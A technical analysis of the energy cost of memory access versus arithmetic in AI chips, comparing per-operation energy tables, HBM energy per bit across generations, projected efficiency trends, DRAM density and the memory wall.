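*Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* (Horowitz, 2014), a keynote at a chip conference, listed the energy of basic operations on chips made in a 45-nanometre process. The number names a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean smaller transistors. *From Picojoules to Gigawatt-Hours* (Fröning, Barley and Gausepohl, 2026) lists these values beside those that Google engineers published in 2021 for 7-nanometre chips. All values are in picojoules, and the memory rows give the energy to read 64 bits.

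| Operation | 45 nm (2014) | 7 nm (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 | 0.34 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 | 1.31 |
| Read from an 8-kilobyte SRAM | 10 | 7.5 |
| Read from a 1-megabyte SRAM | 100 | 14 |
| Read from DDR memory | 1,300–2,600 | 1,300 |
| Read from HBM2 | not listed | 250–450 |

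The energy used by arithmetic fell by about a factor of three between the two columns. The energy to access small SRAM blocks hardly fell, but for the one-megabyte block it fell by a factor of seven, more than Jouppi's remark that SRAM energy has stayed about the same would suggest.

The DDR row is still accurate. It works out at 20 to 41 pJ per bit, and the 29 pJ for DDR5 in the previous table is in the middle of that range. But AI chips no longer use DDR for their weights. Reading 64 bits from HBM4 takes about 195 pJ, which is 7 to 13 times less than in the DDR row.

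### The old ratios in papers from 2026

Patel and Singh estimate that a DRAM access "in modern process technologies" takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules and an arithmetic operation takes a few, a gap of about three orders of magnitude. Their chart labels the modern process "45 nm class", though the same review mentions Amazon's Trainium3, a 3 nm chip that began shipping in December 2025. Vahdatpour and Zhang (2026) write in *Energy-Efficient Software–Hardware Co-Design for Machine Learning* that a DRAM access takes roughly 200 times as much energy as a multiply-add, and an SRAM access about 10 times as much.

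The figure of 200 fits one case in Horowitz's table. Fetching a 32-bit number from DDR memory took 650 to 1,300 pJ, which is 180 to 350 times the 3.7 pJ for multiplying it. The ratio is much higher for an 8-bit integer, between 800 and 1,600, because the fetch takes a quarter as much energy but the multiplication takes only about a twentieth as much.

HBM has lowered the ratio of memory-access energy to arithmetic energy, because fetching each bit takes several times less energy. Arithmetic on smaller numbers has raised it, because a multiplier's energy falls faster than the number of bits. With HBM2 and a 7-nanometre chip, the ratio is between about 95 and 170 for 32-bit floating-point numbers and between about 450 and 800 for 8-bit integers.

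Lee and Bruck use both columns of the table to calculate ratios of 200 to 1,000 for current systems. The upper end is 1,300 pJ for a DDR5 access divided by 1.31 pJ for a 32-bit multiplication. But a 64-bit access delivers two 32-bit numbers, so the ratio per number is about 500. Their figures for HBM give 190 to 340, or half that per number. They extrapolate to a ratio of 3,000 by 2030, which is hard to justify for AI chips because it is far above today's HBM ratios.

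Another weakness of all these ratios is that their denominator is the energy of a bare multiplier circuit, which is only a small part of the energy a processor uses for a multiplication. Fröning and colleagues divided the 400-watt power limit of Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre GPU from 2020, by its peak speed. For 8-bit integers this gives 0.64 pJ per operation, nine times the 0.07 pJ of the bare circuit.

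### Ratios on a real GPU

A ratio useful for judging a real system has to compare the energy used by the whole path from memory with the energy used by all the arithmetic. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) models both for the A100 GPU. The model counts how often a program uses each part of the chip, multiplies each count by an energy figure from published measurements, and adds the power the GPU draws when idle. Over 127 training and inference runs on a single A100, its predictions were typically within 3% to 5% of the measured energy.

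The table converts their figures to the energy per 16-bit number.

| A100 operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| One multiplication or addition in a matrix unit | 0.7 |
| One multiplication or addition in a vector unit | 13 |
| Read from the memory of one core (164 KB) | 25 |
| Read from the shared L2 cache (40 MB) | 75 |
| Read from HBM | 210 |

On the A100, core memory and L2 cache are both SRAM on the GPU chip. A read from HBM takes about 3 times the energy of a read from L2 and 8 times that of a read from core memory. In Horowitz's older table, DRAM took 13 to 26 times as much as the largest SRAM and at least 130 times as much as the smallest. Keeping data in a large cache instead of DRAM would save over 90% of the energy by that table, but it saves about 64% on the A100.

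The gap has narrowed partly because HBM uses less energy, and partly because the GPU chip is large. A one-megabyte SRAM block needs about 0.2 pJ per bit at 7 nanometres, but a read from the A100's L2 cache takes 4.7 pJ per bit. Much of that energy goes into moving data across the chip, which measures 826 square millimetres, or nearly 3 centimetres along each side. A read from HBM takes 13.1 pJ per bit, of which Karfakis and colleagues attribute 4.6 to the memory and 8.5 to the GPU. Adiletta and colleagues attribute part of this energy to the way GPUs spread data across all their memory stacks, which increases the average distance the data travels.

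Moving data farther outside the chip also takes more energy. Karfakis and colleagues also modelled an A100 connected to LPDDR5X memory through a separate link and switch. In their model, each bit takes 5 pJ in the DRAM, 10.5 pJ in the link and switch, and 8.5 pJ in the GPU, for a total of 24 pJ. Sending a bit from one A100 to another takes 8 pJ for the link alone.

The energy difference between vector and matrix arithmetic also comes from moving data. A vector unit fetches its inputs separately for each operation. A matrix unit passes the same inputs along a grid of multipliers, so one fetch serves many operations. The slides *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) report that the 256-by-256 grid in Google's first AI chip reuses data from memory and registers more than 100 times, and that this reuse and simpler control circuits cut the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold.

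Fröning and colleagues' figures show the same pattern. They subtracted the energy of the bare circuit from the total per operation and treated the rest as the energy used to read inputs from memory. For the A100's vector unit, the rest is 0.20 pJ per bit, about the energy of one read from a large SRAM block. For the matrix unit, it is 0.01 to 0.02 pJ per bit, far less than the energy of one read from even the smallest SRAM block in their table, so each read must serve many operations.

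For 16-bit weights, the old ratio of 200 is still roughly right. Multiplying by a weight and adding the result takes two operations in the matrix unit, or 1.4 pJ, while fetching the weight takes 210 pJ, 150 times as much. The agreement is largely a coincidence, because nearly two-thirds of the fetch energy is now used on the GPU, whereas Horowitz's figure covered only the DRAM access. With 4-bit weights, the two ratios no longer agree.

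### Fetching a 4-bit weight and multiplying by it

Hardware often stores a weight in 4 bits and expands it to 16 just before the multiplication, as in the processor design by Adiletta and colleagues. This cuts the energy for fetching the weight to a quarter of what a 16-bit weight needs, but leaves the energy for the arithmetic unchanged.

Reading 4 bits from an HBM4 stack takes 12 pJ. On the A100, which has older memory, it takes 52 pJ, including the energy to move the bits across the chip. In both cases, the table uses an assumed 1.4 pJ for the multiplication and addition, and divides the read energy by the number of multiplications that use those 4 bits.

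| Multiplications per fetch | HBM4 stack alone (pJ per multiplication) | Ratio to arithmetic | A100, whole path (pJ per multiplication) | Ratio to arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 52 | 37 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 32 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 256 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

Fetching and arithmetic use the same amount of energy at about 9 multiplications per fetch for the HBM4 stack alone, and at about 37 for the whole path on the A100. A current GPU with HBM4 should fall between the two, because its memory uses less energy than the A100's but the data still has to cross the chip. Prefill on a 4,000-token text does far more multiplications per fetch than the last row, so the energy used to fetch weights is negligible. Decode at batch size 1 corresponds to the first row.

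At batch size 1 the arithmetic is wasteful as well. The A100's matrix units work on blocks of fixed size and fill the empty places with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues counted up to 64 times as many operations as Llama 3.1 8B needed when it ran in small batches. An operation on zeros still takes 0.37 pJ, so in the worst case the 63 useless multiply-add pairs for each useful pair take about 47 pJ, nearly as much as fetching a 4-bit weight. In their runs, this padding and the memory traffic it causes inside the cores accounted for up to 20.5% of the energy that depends on activity. The share would be larger for a 4-bit model run the same way, because fetching its weights would take less energy.

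Batching does not reduce the energy needed to read the KV cache for each use, because its values are reused only within a request. In Llama 3 8B, each group of four heads, the parallel attention calculations in a layer, shares the same keys and values. Reading a 16-bit value from HBM4 takes 49 pJ, or 12 pJ for each of its four uses, at any batch size. Reading a 4-bit weight for a single multiplication also takes 12 pJ.

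Mixture-of-experts models weaken the benefit of batching for the weights too. If 32 requests to Kimi K3 choose their 16 of 896 experts per layer independently and evenly, each loaded expert processes only about 1.3 tokens on average, so fetching most expert weights still takes nearly as much energy per multiplication as at batch size 1. The server would have to process about 1,800 requests together for each expert to average 32 tokens.

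## How fast memory is becoming more energy-efficient

The energy needed to read one bit from an AI chip's memory is probably falling by about 6% a year, though the evidence allows anything from 2% to 15%. The range is wide because manufacturers and researchers measure different things, and no one has published like-for-like measurements of successive generations of HBM. Pouladian and Xie tried to chart energy per bit from HBM3E to HBM4 in *The Bandwidth Tax*, an investment newsletter from July 2026, but gave up for this reason.

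### HBM2: between 3.9 and 7 picojoules per bit

A figure for energy per bit may cover only the interface between memory and processor, the whole memory stack, or the whole path to the arithmetic units. For HBM3 interfaces, Pouladian and Xie cite 0.29 pJ per bit from Samsung and 0.5 pJ from Intel. Karfakis and colleagues' model gives 13.1 pJ per bit for the whole path on Nvidia's A100 GPU. The highest of these figures is 45 times the lowest, almost entirely because it covers more of the path. The stack is the best basis for comparing generations of memory, because the rest of the path depends on the processor's design.

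Even the figures for the stack differ for HBM2, which reached the market in 2016. *Fine-Grained DRAM* (O'Connor, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2017), by a group mostly from Nvidia, estimates 3.92 pJ per bit from a model based on chip layouts and typical GPU programs. Of this, 2.24 pJ went into moving data inside the stack, 1.21 into activating rows, 0.3 into the interface and the rest into error correction. GDDR5, the graphics memory that HBM was replacing, took 14 pJ per bit. *Understanding Power Consumption and Reliability of High-Bandwidth Memory with Voltage Underscaling* (Nabavi Larimi, Cristal Kestelman and colleagues, 2021) quotes nearly 7 pJ per bit for HBM2 and 25 for ordinary DDR memory.

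Olgun and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured the current drawn by 36 real HBM2 chips on 18 boards. The boards have programmable processors, which let the researchers send individual commands to the memory. They repeated one type of command at a time for 30 minutes, until the temperature had settled, and then recorded the current. On average, a chip drew 2.88 amperes when reading, 1.98 when writing, 0.70 when refreshing and 0.27 when idle. Reading draws more current than writing because the memory has to drive the signals to the processor.

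At 1.2 volts, 2.88 amperes is 3.5 watts. The chips were delivering about 614 gigabits per second, so each bit took 5.6 pJ. Energy per bit hardly changed at half the speed, but it did vary with the data. A chip that read only zeros used 3.4 pJ per bit, and one that read the most demanding of the fixed test patterns used 6.9 pJ. The same memory can therefore match nearly every figure published for HBM2, depending on the data it reads.

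The data's location on the die mattered less. Reading from two of the four groups of memory banks took 8.1% more current than reading from the other two, probably because data from the first two travels through longer wires.

The measurements also cast doubt on low estimates from models. Olgun and colleagues simulated Llama 3.1 8B in decode with eight requests at a time. DRAMSim3, a common simulator, predicted 2.2 watts for memory that drew 4.2 watts. For reading zeros, the model by O'Connor and colleagues implied a current of 966 milliamperes, against 1,716 measured. The Zurich group's own model, built from its measurements, had an average error of about 8%.

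All these figures assume memory running at or near full speed. Nabavi Larimi and colleagues found that idle HBM2 draws nearly a third of its full-load power. The currents that Olgun and colleagues reported imply only about a tenth, but they subtracted the 821 milliamperes their sensors showed with the memory switched off. Adding that back gives about 30%, so the two results may differ only in whether they include that current.

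Adiletta and colleagues found that four Nvidia H100 GPUs used only 32% of their memory bandwidth while running the decode phase of a 70-billion-parameter model. If idle power is between a tenth and a third of full-load power, memory at that load uses 20% to 70% more energy per bit than at full load.

### HBM3E measured and HBM4 projected

The Zurich group then tested its model on newer memory. On three H200 GPUs, a program that read memory as fast as possible reached 4.52 terabytes per second, 94% of the rated maximum. At that speed, the 248 watts of memory power reported by the GPUs' own sensors equal 6.9 pJ per bit, slightly more than the 6.5 calculated from the rated bandwidth.

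Olgun and colleagues predicted this result by scaling up the currents they had measured on HBM2 to the speed of HBM3E. Nvidia does not disclose the supply voltage, so they tried the whole range the standard allows. The prediction was 2.4% off at the nominal 1.1 volts and about 5% off at either end of the range.

The close match suggests that much of the efficiency gain from HBM2 to HBM3E came from lowering the supply voltage from 1.2 to about 1.1 volts. The prediction assumes that HBM3E needs as much current for a given speed as HBM2 did, so if newer manufacturing processes had greatly reduced the energy needed to read data, the model should have predicted far too much power. Errors could have cancelled out, since the GPU's power measurement includes some power that the model leaves out, and the model's estimates for idle memory were 12% to 20% off. Still, the result makes Xu and colleagues'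 claim that DRAM efficiency stalled after 2015 look stronger for HBM than for mobile memory.

Olgun and colleagues had no HBM4 chips to measure, so they adapted their HBM3E model by doubling the width of the interface and applying HBM4's separate voltages for the memory core and the interface. The table compares the results with HBM3E at its top speed of 6.4 gigabits per second (Gbps) per pin.

| HBM4 core voltage | HBM4 interface voltage | Energy per bit at 6.4 Gbps | Energy per bit at 8.0 Gbps |
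|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 V | 0.9 V | 3.7% lower | the same, within 0.1% |
| 1.05 V | 0.7 V | 5.3% lower | 1.5% lower |
| 1.00 V | 0.7 V | 9.5% lower | 6.0% lower |

Most of the saving disappears at the higher speed. In the first row's configuration, energy per bit rises from 6.24 pJ at 4.8 Gbps to 6.73 pJ at 8.0 Gbps. Olgun and colleagues attribute this increase to the energy used to activate memory rows, which grows with speed in their model.

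The projection is probably too pessimistic. It assumes that HBM4 draws the same currents as HBM3E, so it leaves out any further savings from better manufacturing, which the researchers acknowledge are possible. It also multiplies those currents by the lower voltage, so power falls only in proportion to voltage. When Nabavi Larimi and colleagues lowered the supply of real HBM2 from 1.2 to 0.98 volts, power fell by a factor of 1.5, which matches the rule that the energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage. By that rule, lowering the core voltage from 1.1 to 1.0 volts would save 17% of the core's energy, not 9%.

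The projection also extrapolates far beyond the measured speeds. The fastest HBM2 measurements were at 1.2 Gbps per pin, less than a sixth of the speed projected for HBM4.

### What the manufacturers claim

According to Micron's *High-bandwidth memory* page, HBM4 is 20% more power-efficient than HBM3E, measured in picojoules per bit for twelve-die stacks at similar speeds. Samsung's *Decarbonizing Our Value Chain* reports a 40% improvement for its HBM4 over HBM3E. Pouladian and Xie write that Samsung expects a further 16% improvement from the next version, HBM4E.

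A 20% gain in efficiency could mean 20% less energy per bit, or 20% more bits per joule, which is 17% less energy per bit. Samsung's 40% gain could likewise mean 40% or 29% less energy per bit.

The two companies also started from different DRAM processes. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026) report in *ISSCC 2026* that Samsung skipped a generation of DRAM manufacturing between its HBM3E and its HBM4. Samsung also moved the bottom die of the stack to a 4-nanometre logic process and cut the interface voltage from 1.1 to 0.75 volts. Micron's HBM3E already used a newer DRAM process than Samsung's, so Micron had less to gain.

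A rough calculation suggests that Samsung's claim is believable if it means 1.4 times as many bits per joule at moderate speed, which is a 29% cut in energy per bit. The interface takes about 14% of the energy in the breakdown that Adiletta and colleagues cite. Its lower voltage saves about half of that by the square law, or 7 to 8% of the total. The rest of the stack would then have to use about 25% less energy. Lowering the core voltage from 1.1 volts to about 0.95 would be enough, and Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung's chip reached 11 Gbps with a core voltage below one volt. A 40% cut would require a core voltage of about 0.87 volts or a large contribution from the new manufacturing process. The chip needs higher voltages to reach its maximum of 13 Gbps, which reduces the gain.

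Micron's comparison at "similar speeds" also leaves out the effect of running HBM4 faster. Customers buy HBM4 mainly for its speed, and in the Zurich projection an energy saving of 9.5% at equal speed shrinks to 6% at full speed.

### Why HBM3E can take 3.4 or 6.9 picojoules

Adiletta and colleagues used 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3E, a figure from a 2023 conference paper on memory packaging. The H200 measurement is twice as high. At least three differences could explain the gap.

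The first is how much of each row the processor reads. To match the H200 test, Olgun and colleagues simulated a program that opens a random row, reads four small pieces of it and closes it again. If, as they explain, the rise from 6.24 to 6.73 pJ per bit in their HBM4 projection comes entirely from opening rows, then opening rows takes about 1.9 pJ per bit at the higher speed. A processor that reads weights in long stretches would avoid most of that energy, bringing the total down from 6.7 pJ per bit to about 5.

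The data itself could account for much of the remainder, since the energy on HBM2 varied by a factor of two depending on the data. The GPU's sensor may also include losses outside the memory stack, which a manufacturer's figure may leave out.

| Memory | Energy (pJ per bit) | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 3.9 | Stack, modelled | O'Connor and colleagues |
| HBM2 | 5.6 | Stack, measured while reading | Olgun and colleagues |
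| HBM2 | nearly 7 | Stack, quoted | Nabavi Larimi and colleagues |
| HBM in the A100 | 13.1 | Whole path, modelled | Karfakis and colleagues |
| HBM3 | 0.29 and 0.5 | Interface only | Pouladian and Xie |
| HBM3E | 3.4 | Stack, reported | Adiletta and colleagues |
| HBM3E | 6.9 | Memory power reported by the GPU | Olgun and colleagues |
| HBM4 | 3 | Stack, rough power divided by bandwidth | Ma and Patterson |
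| HBM4 | 6.3 to 6.7 | Stack, projected | Olgun and colleagues |

At the standard's 2,048 gigabytes per second, an HBM4 stack would draw about 50 watts at 3 pJ per bit and 110 watts at 6.7 pJ per bit. This twofold uncertainty in energy per bit does not imply a twofold uncertainty in how fast it is falling. If the ratio of measured to rated energy is the same in every generation, both fall at the same rate.

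### Mobile memory and SRAM

LPDDR has a longer and steadier record of improvement. LPDDR4X brought an 18% saving, and the planned saving for LPDDR5 was 20%. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Samsung then reduced read power by 27% and write power by 22% in LPDDR6, mainly by running more of the chip's circuits from the lower of two supply voltages.

If the LPDDR6 figure is relative to the previous generation, the three steps together cut read energy by about 52%. LPDDR4 came out around 2014 and LPDDR6 about eleven years later, so the average reduction is 6 to 7% a year. Any saving between LPDDR5 and its faster successor, LPDDR5X, would add to this reduction. All three figures come from Samsung, and one of them was a target, so the true rate could also be lower.

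The energy needed to read SRAM has fallen much faster for a large block than for a small one. Between the 45- and 7-nanometre processes, which entered production about a decade apart, it fell sevenfold for a one-megabyte block but by only about 3% a year for an eight-kilobyte block.

Large blocks gained more because smaller cells also shortened the wires between them. Cells have now almost stopped shrinking, so little of this improvement remains. TSMC's densest SRAM cell takes up 0.027 square micrometres at 7 nanometres and 0.021 at both 5 nanometres and the widely used N3E version of the 3-nanometre process.

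The cell is hard to shrink because its six transistors have to be well matched. Two pairs hold the bit by opposing each other, and the other two transistors connect the cell to the outside. In very small transistors, random differences in the material can make one side of the cell stronger than the other, so that the bit flips when the processor reads it. Designers prevent this with larger transistors or a higher voltage, both of which use more energy.

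### Why arithmetic improved faster

Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, described a 1,000-fold gain in the inference speed of a single chip over ten years, from 4 trillion operations per second on the K20X in 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. Four factors multiply to the total:

- number formats, from 32 bits down to 8: about 16-fold
- complex instructions: about 12.5-fold
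- manufacturing, from 28 to 5 nanometres: about 2.5-fold
- sparsity, the skipping of zeros: about 2-fold

This is a gain in speed. The K20X was rated at 235 watts and the H100 at 700, so operations per joule rose less, about 340-fold. Without sparsity, which helps only if enough of the numbers are zero, the gain is about 170-fold. Part of that gain comes from less precise arithmetic. For calculations that stay at 32 bits, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, cites a doubling of GPU efficiency every 2.7 years, so the energy per operation falls by about 23% a year.

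Shorter numbers reduce the energy of multiplication more than they reduce memory traffic. A simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so it needs 16 combinations for two 4-bit numbers and 256 for two 16-bit numbers. Cutting the length to a quarter therefore cuts the energy of multiplication about 16-fold, but it cuts the traffic from memory only fourfold and does not change the energy per bit moved.

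Complex instructions save energy by spreading the overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic, but memory has much less overhead of this kind to remove. In Dally's figures for 45-nanometre chips, fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs takes about 30 pJ, while a single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 pJ. An instruction that multiplies whole matrices uses 110 pJ for arithmetic with the same 30 pJ of overhead. The nearest equivalent in memory is the energy used to activate a row, but reading a long stretch of the row already spreads that energy over many bits. The remaining energy is mostly used to send data through wires.

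Manufacturing progress does little for memory's energy efficiency because of the wires. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu found that a centimetre of wire on a chip has had a capacitance of about 2 picofarads since at least 2007, and the industry's roadmap projects no decrease over the next 15 years. Changing that wire's voltage by 1.1 volts takes 1.2 pJ, however small the transistors at its ends are. The wires don't get shorter either, because manufacturers use smaller cells to store more on each die rather than to shrink the die. Micron's HBM3E package still measures 11 by 11 millimetres. The cells also shrink slowly now, and according to SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall*, DRAM density only doubled in the last decade.

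Lowering the voltage is the main remaining way to make fast memory more energy-efficient, but too low a voltage causes errors. When Nabavi Larimi and colleagues gradually lowered the supply voltage of their two HBM2 stacks, the first errors appeared at 0.97 volts. Nearly every bit was wrong at 0.84 volts, and below 0.81 volts the memory stopped responding. At 0.85 volts, power was 2.3 times lower than normal, partly because many bits were stuck and no longer used energy to switch.

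The 33% saving at 0.98 volts came without errors and equals more than six years of progress at 6% a year. But lowering the voltage that far uses up the safety margin that manufacturers leave for hot or weak chips, and the test ran at only 35 °C. Olgun and colleagues' HBM2 chips were at 48 to 64 °C even when idle.

Arithmetic can still become much more energy-efficient. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the limit for a conventional chip from the minimum energy needed to switch its transistors and charge its wires. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4 bits, equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits. The H100 achieves about 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement, though that figure is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction. At one doubling every 2.7 years, that would take about 21 years.

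This limit does not apply to memory, because the calculation considers only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, with at most 190 nanometres of wire per transistor. A bit from HBM travels about a centimetre, some 50,000 times as far. At 0.6 volts, the top of the range assumed for future processors, a one-centimetre wire would still take 0.36 pJ per voltage change, only 3.4 times less than at 1.1 volts. Larger savings require shortening the distance, which means arranging memory and processor differently.

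### A low, a central and a high rate

The table converts the main comparisons into yearly rates, assuming two years between HBM3E and HBM4.

| Comparison | Fall in energy per bit | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3E to HBM4 at full speed, projected by Olgun and colleagues | 0 to 6% | 0 to 3% |
| HBM2 in 2017 to HBM3E in 2023, 3.92 to 3.44 pJ | 12% | 2% |
| LPDDR4 to LPDDR6, Samsung's figures | 52% | 6 to 7% |
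| HBM3E to HBM4, Micron | 17 to 20% | 9 to 11% |
| HBM3E to HBM4, Samsung | 29 to 40% | 15 to 23% |

Micron also claimed in 2023 that its HBM3E delivered 2.5 times the performance per watt of HBM2E. Over the five years since the HBM2E standard, that would be about 17% a year. This claim is hard to reconcile with the H200 measurements, which show little gain over HBM2.

The low rate is 2% a year, in line with the Zurich projection and the 2017 model. A rate of zero is possible for one generation, but unlikely for several in a row while manufacturers keep lowering voltages. The high rate is 15%, based on the milder reading of Samsung's claim and the assumption that the company can repeat that improvement every two years. The central rate of 6% matches the long record of LPDDR and falls between the independent projection for HBM4 and Micron's claim.

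| Rate | Energy per bit after 5 years | After 10 years | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 2% a year | 90% of today's | 82% | 34 years |
| Central, 6% a year | 73% | 54% | 11 years |
| High, 15% a year | 44% | 20% | 4 years |

The central rate is a judgement, but anyone with access to an Nvidia Rubin GPU, which uses HBM4, could check it by repeating the H200 test. Two years of progress would reduce the H200's 6.9 pJ per bit to about 6.6 pJ at the low rate, 6.1 pJ at the central rate and 5.0 pJ at the high rate.

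## Whether memory capacity and bandwidth keep up

Memory capacity per AI chip has grown about as fast as the largest open models, measured in gigabytes, but only because developers were storing each parameter in fewer bits. Memory bandwidth grew much more slowly than arithmetic speed between the 1990s and 2022. Since then, chipmakers have kept the two growing at roughly the same rate, partly by putting more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on each chip. As a result, memory has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. It is also scarce in 2026.

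### How many chips a model needs merely to fit

When a model is too big for one chip, engineers split it across several. Janapa Reddi (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 70B in *MLSYS·IM*, which describes a tool for estimating how fast AI systems run. The model's 16-bit weights take up 140 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least two GPUs, which must exchange intermediate results as they run.

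The table gives the smallest number of GPUs that can hold the weights of five open or well-documented models. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the memory of the H100, H200 and B200, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists the B300's. The figure for Kimi K3 includes the parts that Moonshot probably stores at 16 bits.

| Model | Weights (GB) | A100 or H100 (80 GB) | H200 (141 GB) | B200 (180 GB) | B300 (288 GB) |
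|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 350 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 810 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1,000 | 13 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 1,480 | 19 | 11 | 9 | 6 |

Holding GPT-3's weights took five of the 80-gigabyte A100s that Nvidia introduced in 2020, and holding Kimi K3's takes six B300s. By this measure capacity has kept pace, since memory per GPU grew 3.6-fold in about five years, or 29% a year, while the weights grew 27% a year.

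Memory will have a harder time keeping pace from now on. Parameters grew by about 60% a year, faster than memory per GPU, and developers made up the difference by cutting the bits per parameter from 16 to 4, which they can hardly repeat. If parameters and memory per GPU keep growing at their past rates, the number of GPUs that the largest open model needs will grow by 24% a year and double in a little over three years.

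Large companies can cope with that for a long time. Nvidia sells racks of 72 connected GPUs, and a rack of B300s has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, enough for 14 copies of Kimi K3. If the rack stores one copy, the rest of the memory is available for KV caches. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of B200-class GPUs with 13.4 terabytes of memory running Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters. The model's weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. Each token in the KV cache takes 35 kilobytes, about a quarter of what the much smaller Llama 3 8B needs, because Kimi K2.6 stores its keys and values in compressed form at 8 bits. The remaining 12.9 terabytes could hold the caches of nearly 2,900 texts of 128,000 tokens each.

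### The slowdown in DRAM density

Memory dies that hold 8 gigabits came out in 2014, and Ma and Patterson expect capacity per die to take more than ten years to quadruple from there. Earlier quadruplings took three to six years, so annual density growth has fallen from between 26% and 59% to less than 15%.

The capacitor in each cell is the main obstacle to shrinking DRAM. It has to hold enough charge to shift the bitline's voltage noticeably, so manufacturers have made it narrower but taller. It is now so thin for its height that each further step is difficult to manufacture.

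HBM capacity has grown faster than density because manufacturers also stack more dies. Ma and Patterson list the maximum values for each generation.

| Generation | Year | Die (GB) | Dies per stack | Stack (GB) | Stack bandwidth (GB/s) | Nvidia GPU and its stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 128 | none |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 307 | V100, 4 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 461 | A100, 5 |
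| HBM3 | 2022 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 819 | H100, 5 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 3 | 16 | 48 | 1,254 | B100, 8 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 2,048 | R100 (Rubin), 8 |

The capacity and bandwidth of a stack each grew 16-fold in 13 years, or 24% a year. Only a factor of four in capacity came from denser dies, and the rest came from stacking 16 dies instead of 4. Nvidia also doubled the total per GPU by going from four stacks to eight.

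Neither the height nor the number of stacks can keep growing at this rate for long. Taller stacks are harder to manufacture, and in Adiletta and colleagues' energy model each layer that a bit passes through adds about 0.15 pJ. The length of the processor's edge limits the number of stacks. According to SemiAnalysis, more than a thousand wires connect an HBM3E stack to the processor, and the stack has to sit right beside the processor's edge to keep delay and energy low. Nvidia made room for eight stacks by building its Blackwell GPUs, the B100, B200 and B300, from two processor dies. Each die has four stacks beside it, one fewer than the H100's single die has.

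A phone has no room for extra stacks or extra chips, so the slowdown in density affects it directly. When density grows 15% a year, the memory that fits in the same space takes five years to double. Phones benefit more from the falling number of parameters a given task requires.

### The memory wall from 1990 to 2024

Concern about memory bandwidth is older than modern neural networks. Gholami and colleagues trace it to John Ousterhout, who tested operating systems and concluded in 1990 that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processor speed. In 1995, William Wulf and Sally McKee named the problem the memory wall.

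Wulf and McKee considered a processor that finds 80% of its data in a cache, a small and fast memory on the chip, and fetches the other 20% from DRAM. If the processor does one operation per clock cycle, it needs DRAM once every five cycles. When a fetch takes longer than that, the processor has to wait, and faster arithmetic no longer helps. Processors and DRAM were both improving exponentially, but processors were improving faster, and Wulf and McKee noted that "the difference between diverging exponentials also grows exponentially."

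Gholami and colleagues tested this prediction against two decades of hardware. They measured peak arithmetic speed relative to the R10000, the processor used for LeNet-5, a 1998 digit-recognition network, and compared it with the bandwidth of DRAM and of the interconnects between chips.

| | Growth in 20 years | Growth every two years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 60,000-fold | 3.0× | 1.73× |
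| DRAM bandwidth | 100-fold | 1.6× | 1.26× |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 30-fold | 1.4× | 1.18× |

The slow growth of interconnect bandwidth makes it harder to relieve a shortage of memory by spreading a model over more chips, because the chips then have to exchange data through links that have improved even less than DRAM.

The 600-fold gap between arithmetic and DRAM overstates the steady trend, because it partly reflects a one-time change from a general-purpose processor, the R10000, to later entries that include chips built for parallel arithmetic. Ma and Patterson compare Nvidia GPUs with one another and find a smaller gap. From 2012 to 2022, the speed of 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold and memory bandwidth 17-fold, or 55% a year against 33%.

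But language models do not use 64-bit arithmetic, and most of Nvidia's gains came from shorter numbers. Dally's figures show inference speed rising 1,000-fold over about the same decade, as numbers shrank from 32 bits to 8. The shorter format also let the same bandwidth carry four times as many numbers. Bandwidth measured in numbers rather than bytes therefore rose about 68-fold, so arithmetic speed grew about 15 times as much as bandwidth, or half that without Dally's allowance for skipping zeros.

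When a chip's arithmetic outgrows its bandwidth, more of its arithmetic units stand idle, but the model doesn't run more slowly. Whether bandwidth keeps up with models depends on how many bytes each token needs, and it has kept up well since 2020. Five A100s, at about 2 terabytes per second each, could read GPT-3's 350 gigabytes about 29 times a second, which limits a single user to that many tokens per second during decode. Six B300s have a combined bandwidth of 48 terabytes per second, and Kimi K3 needs about 135 gigabytes per token, so the limit is about 355 tokens per second. Higher bandwidth per GPU accounts for a factor of four in this improvement, fewer bytes read per token for a factor of 2.6, and the extra GPU for the rest.

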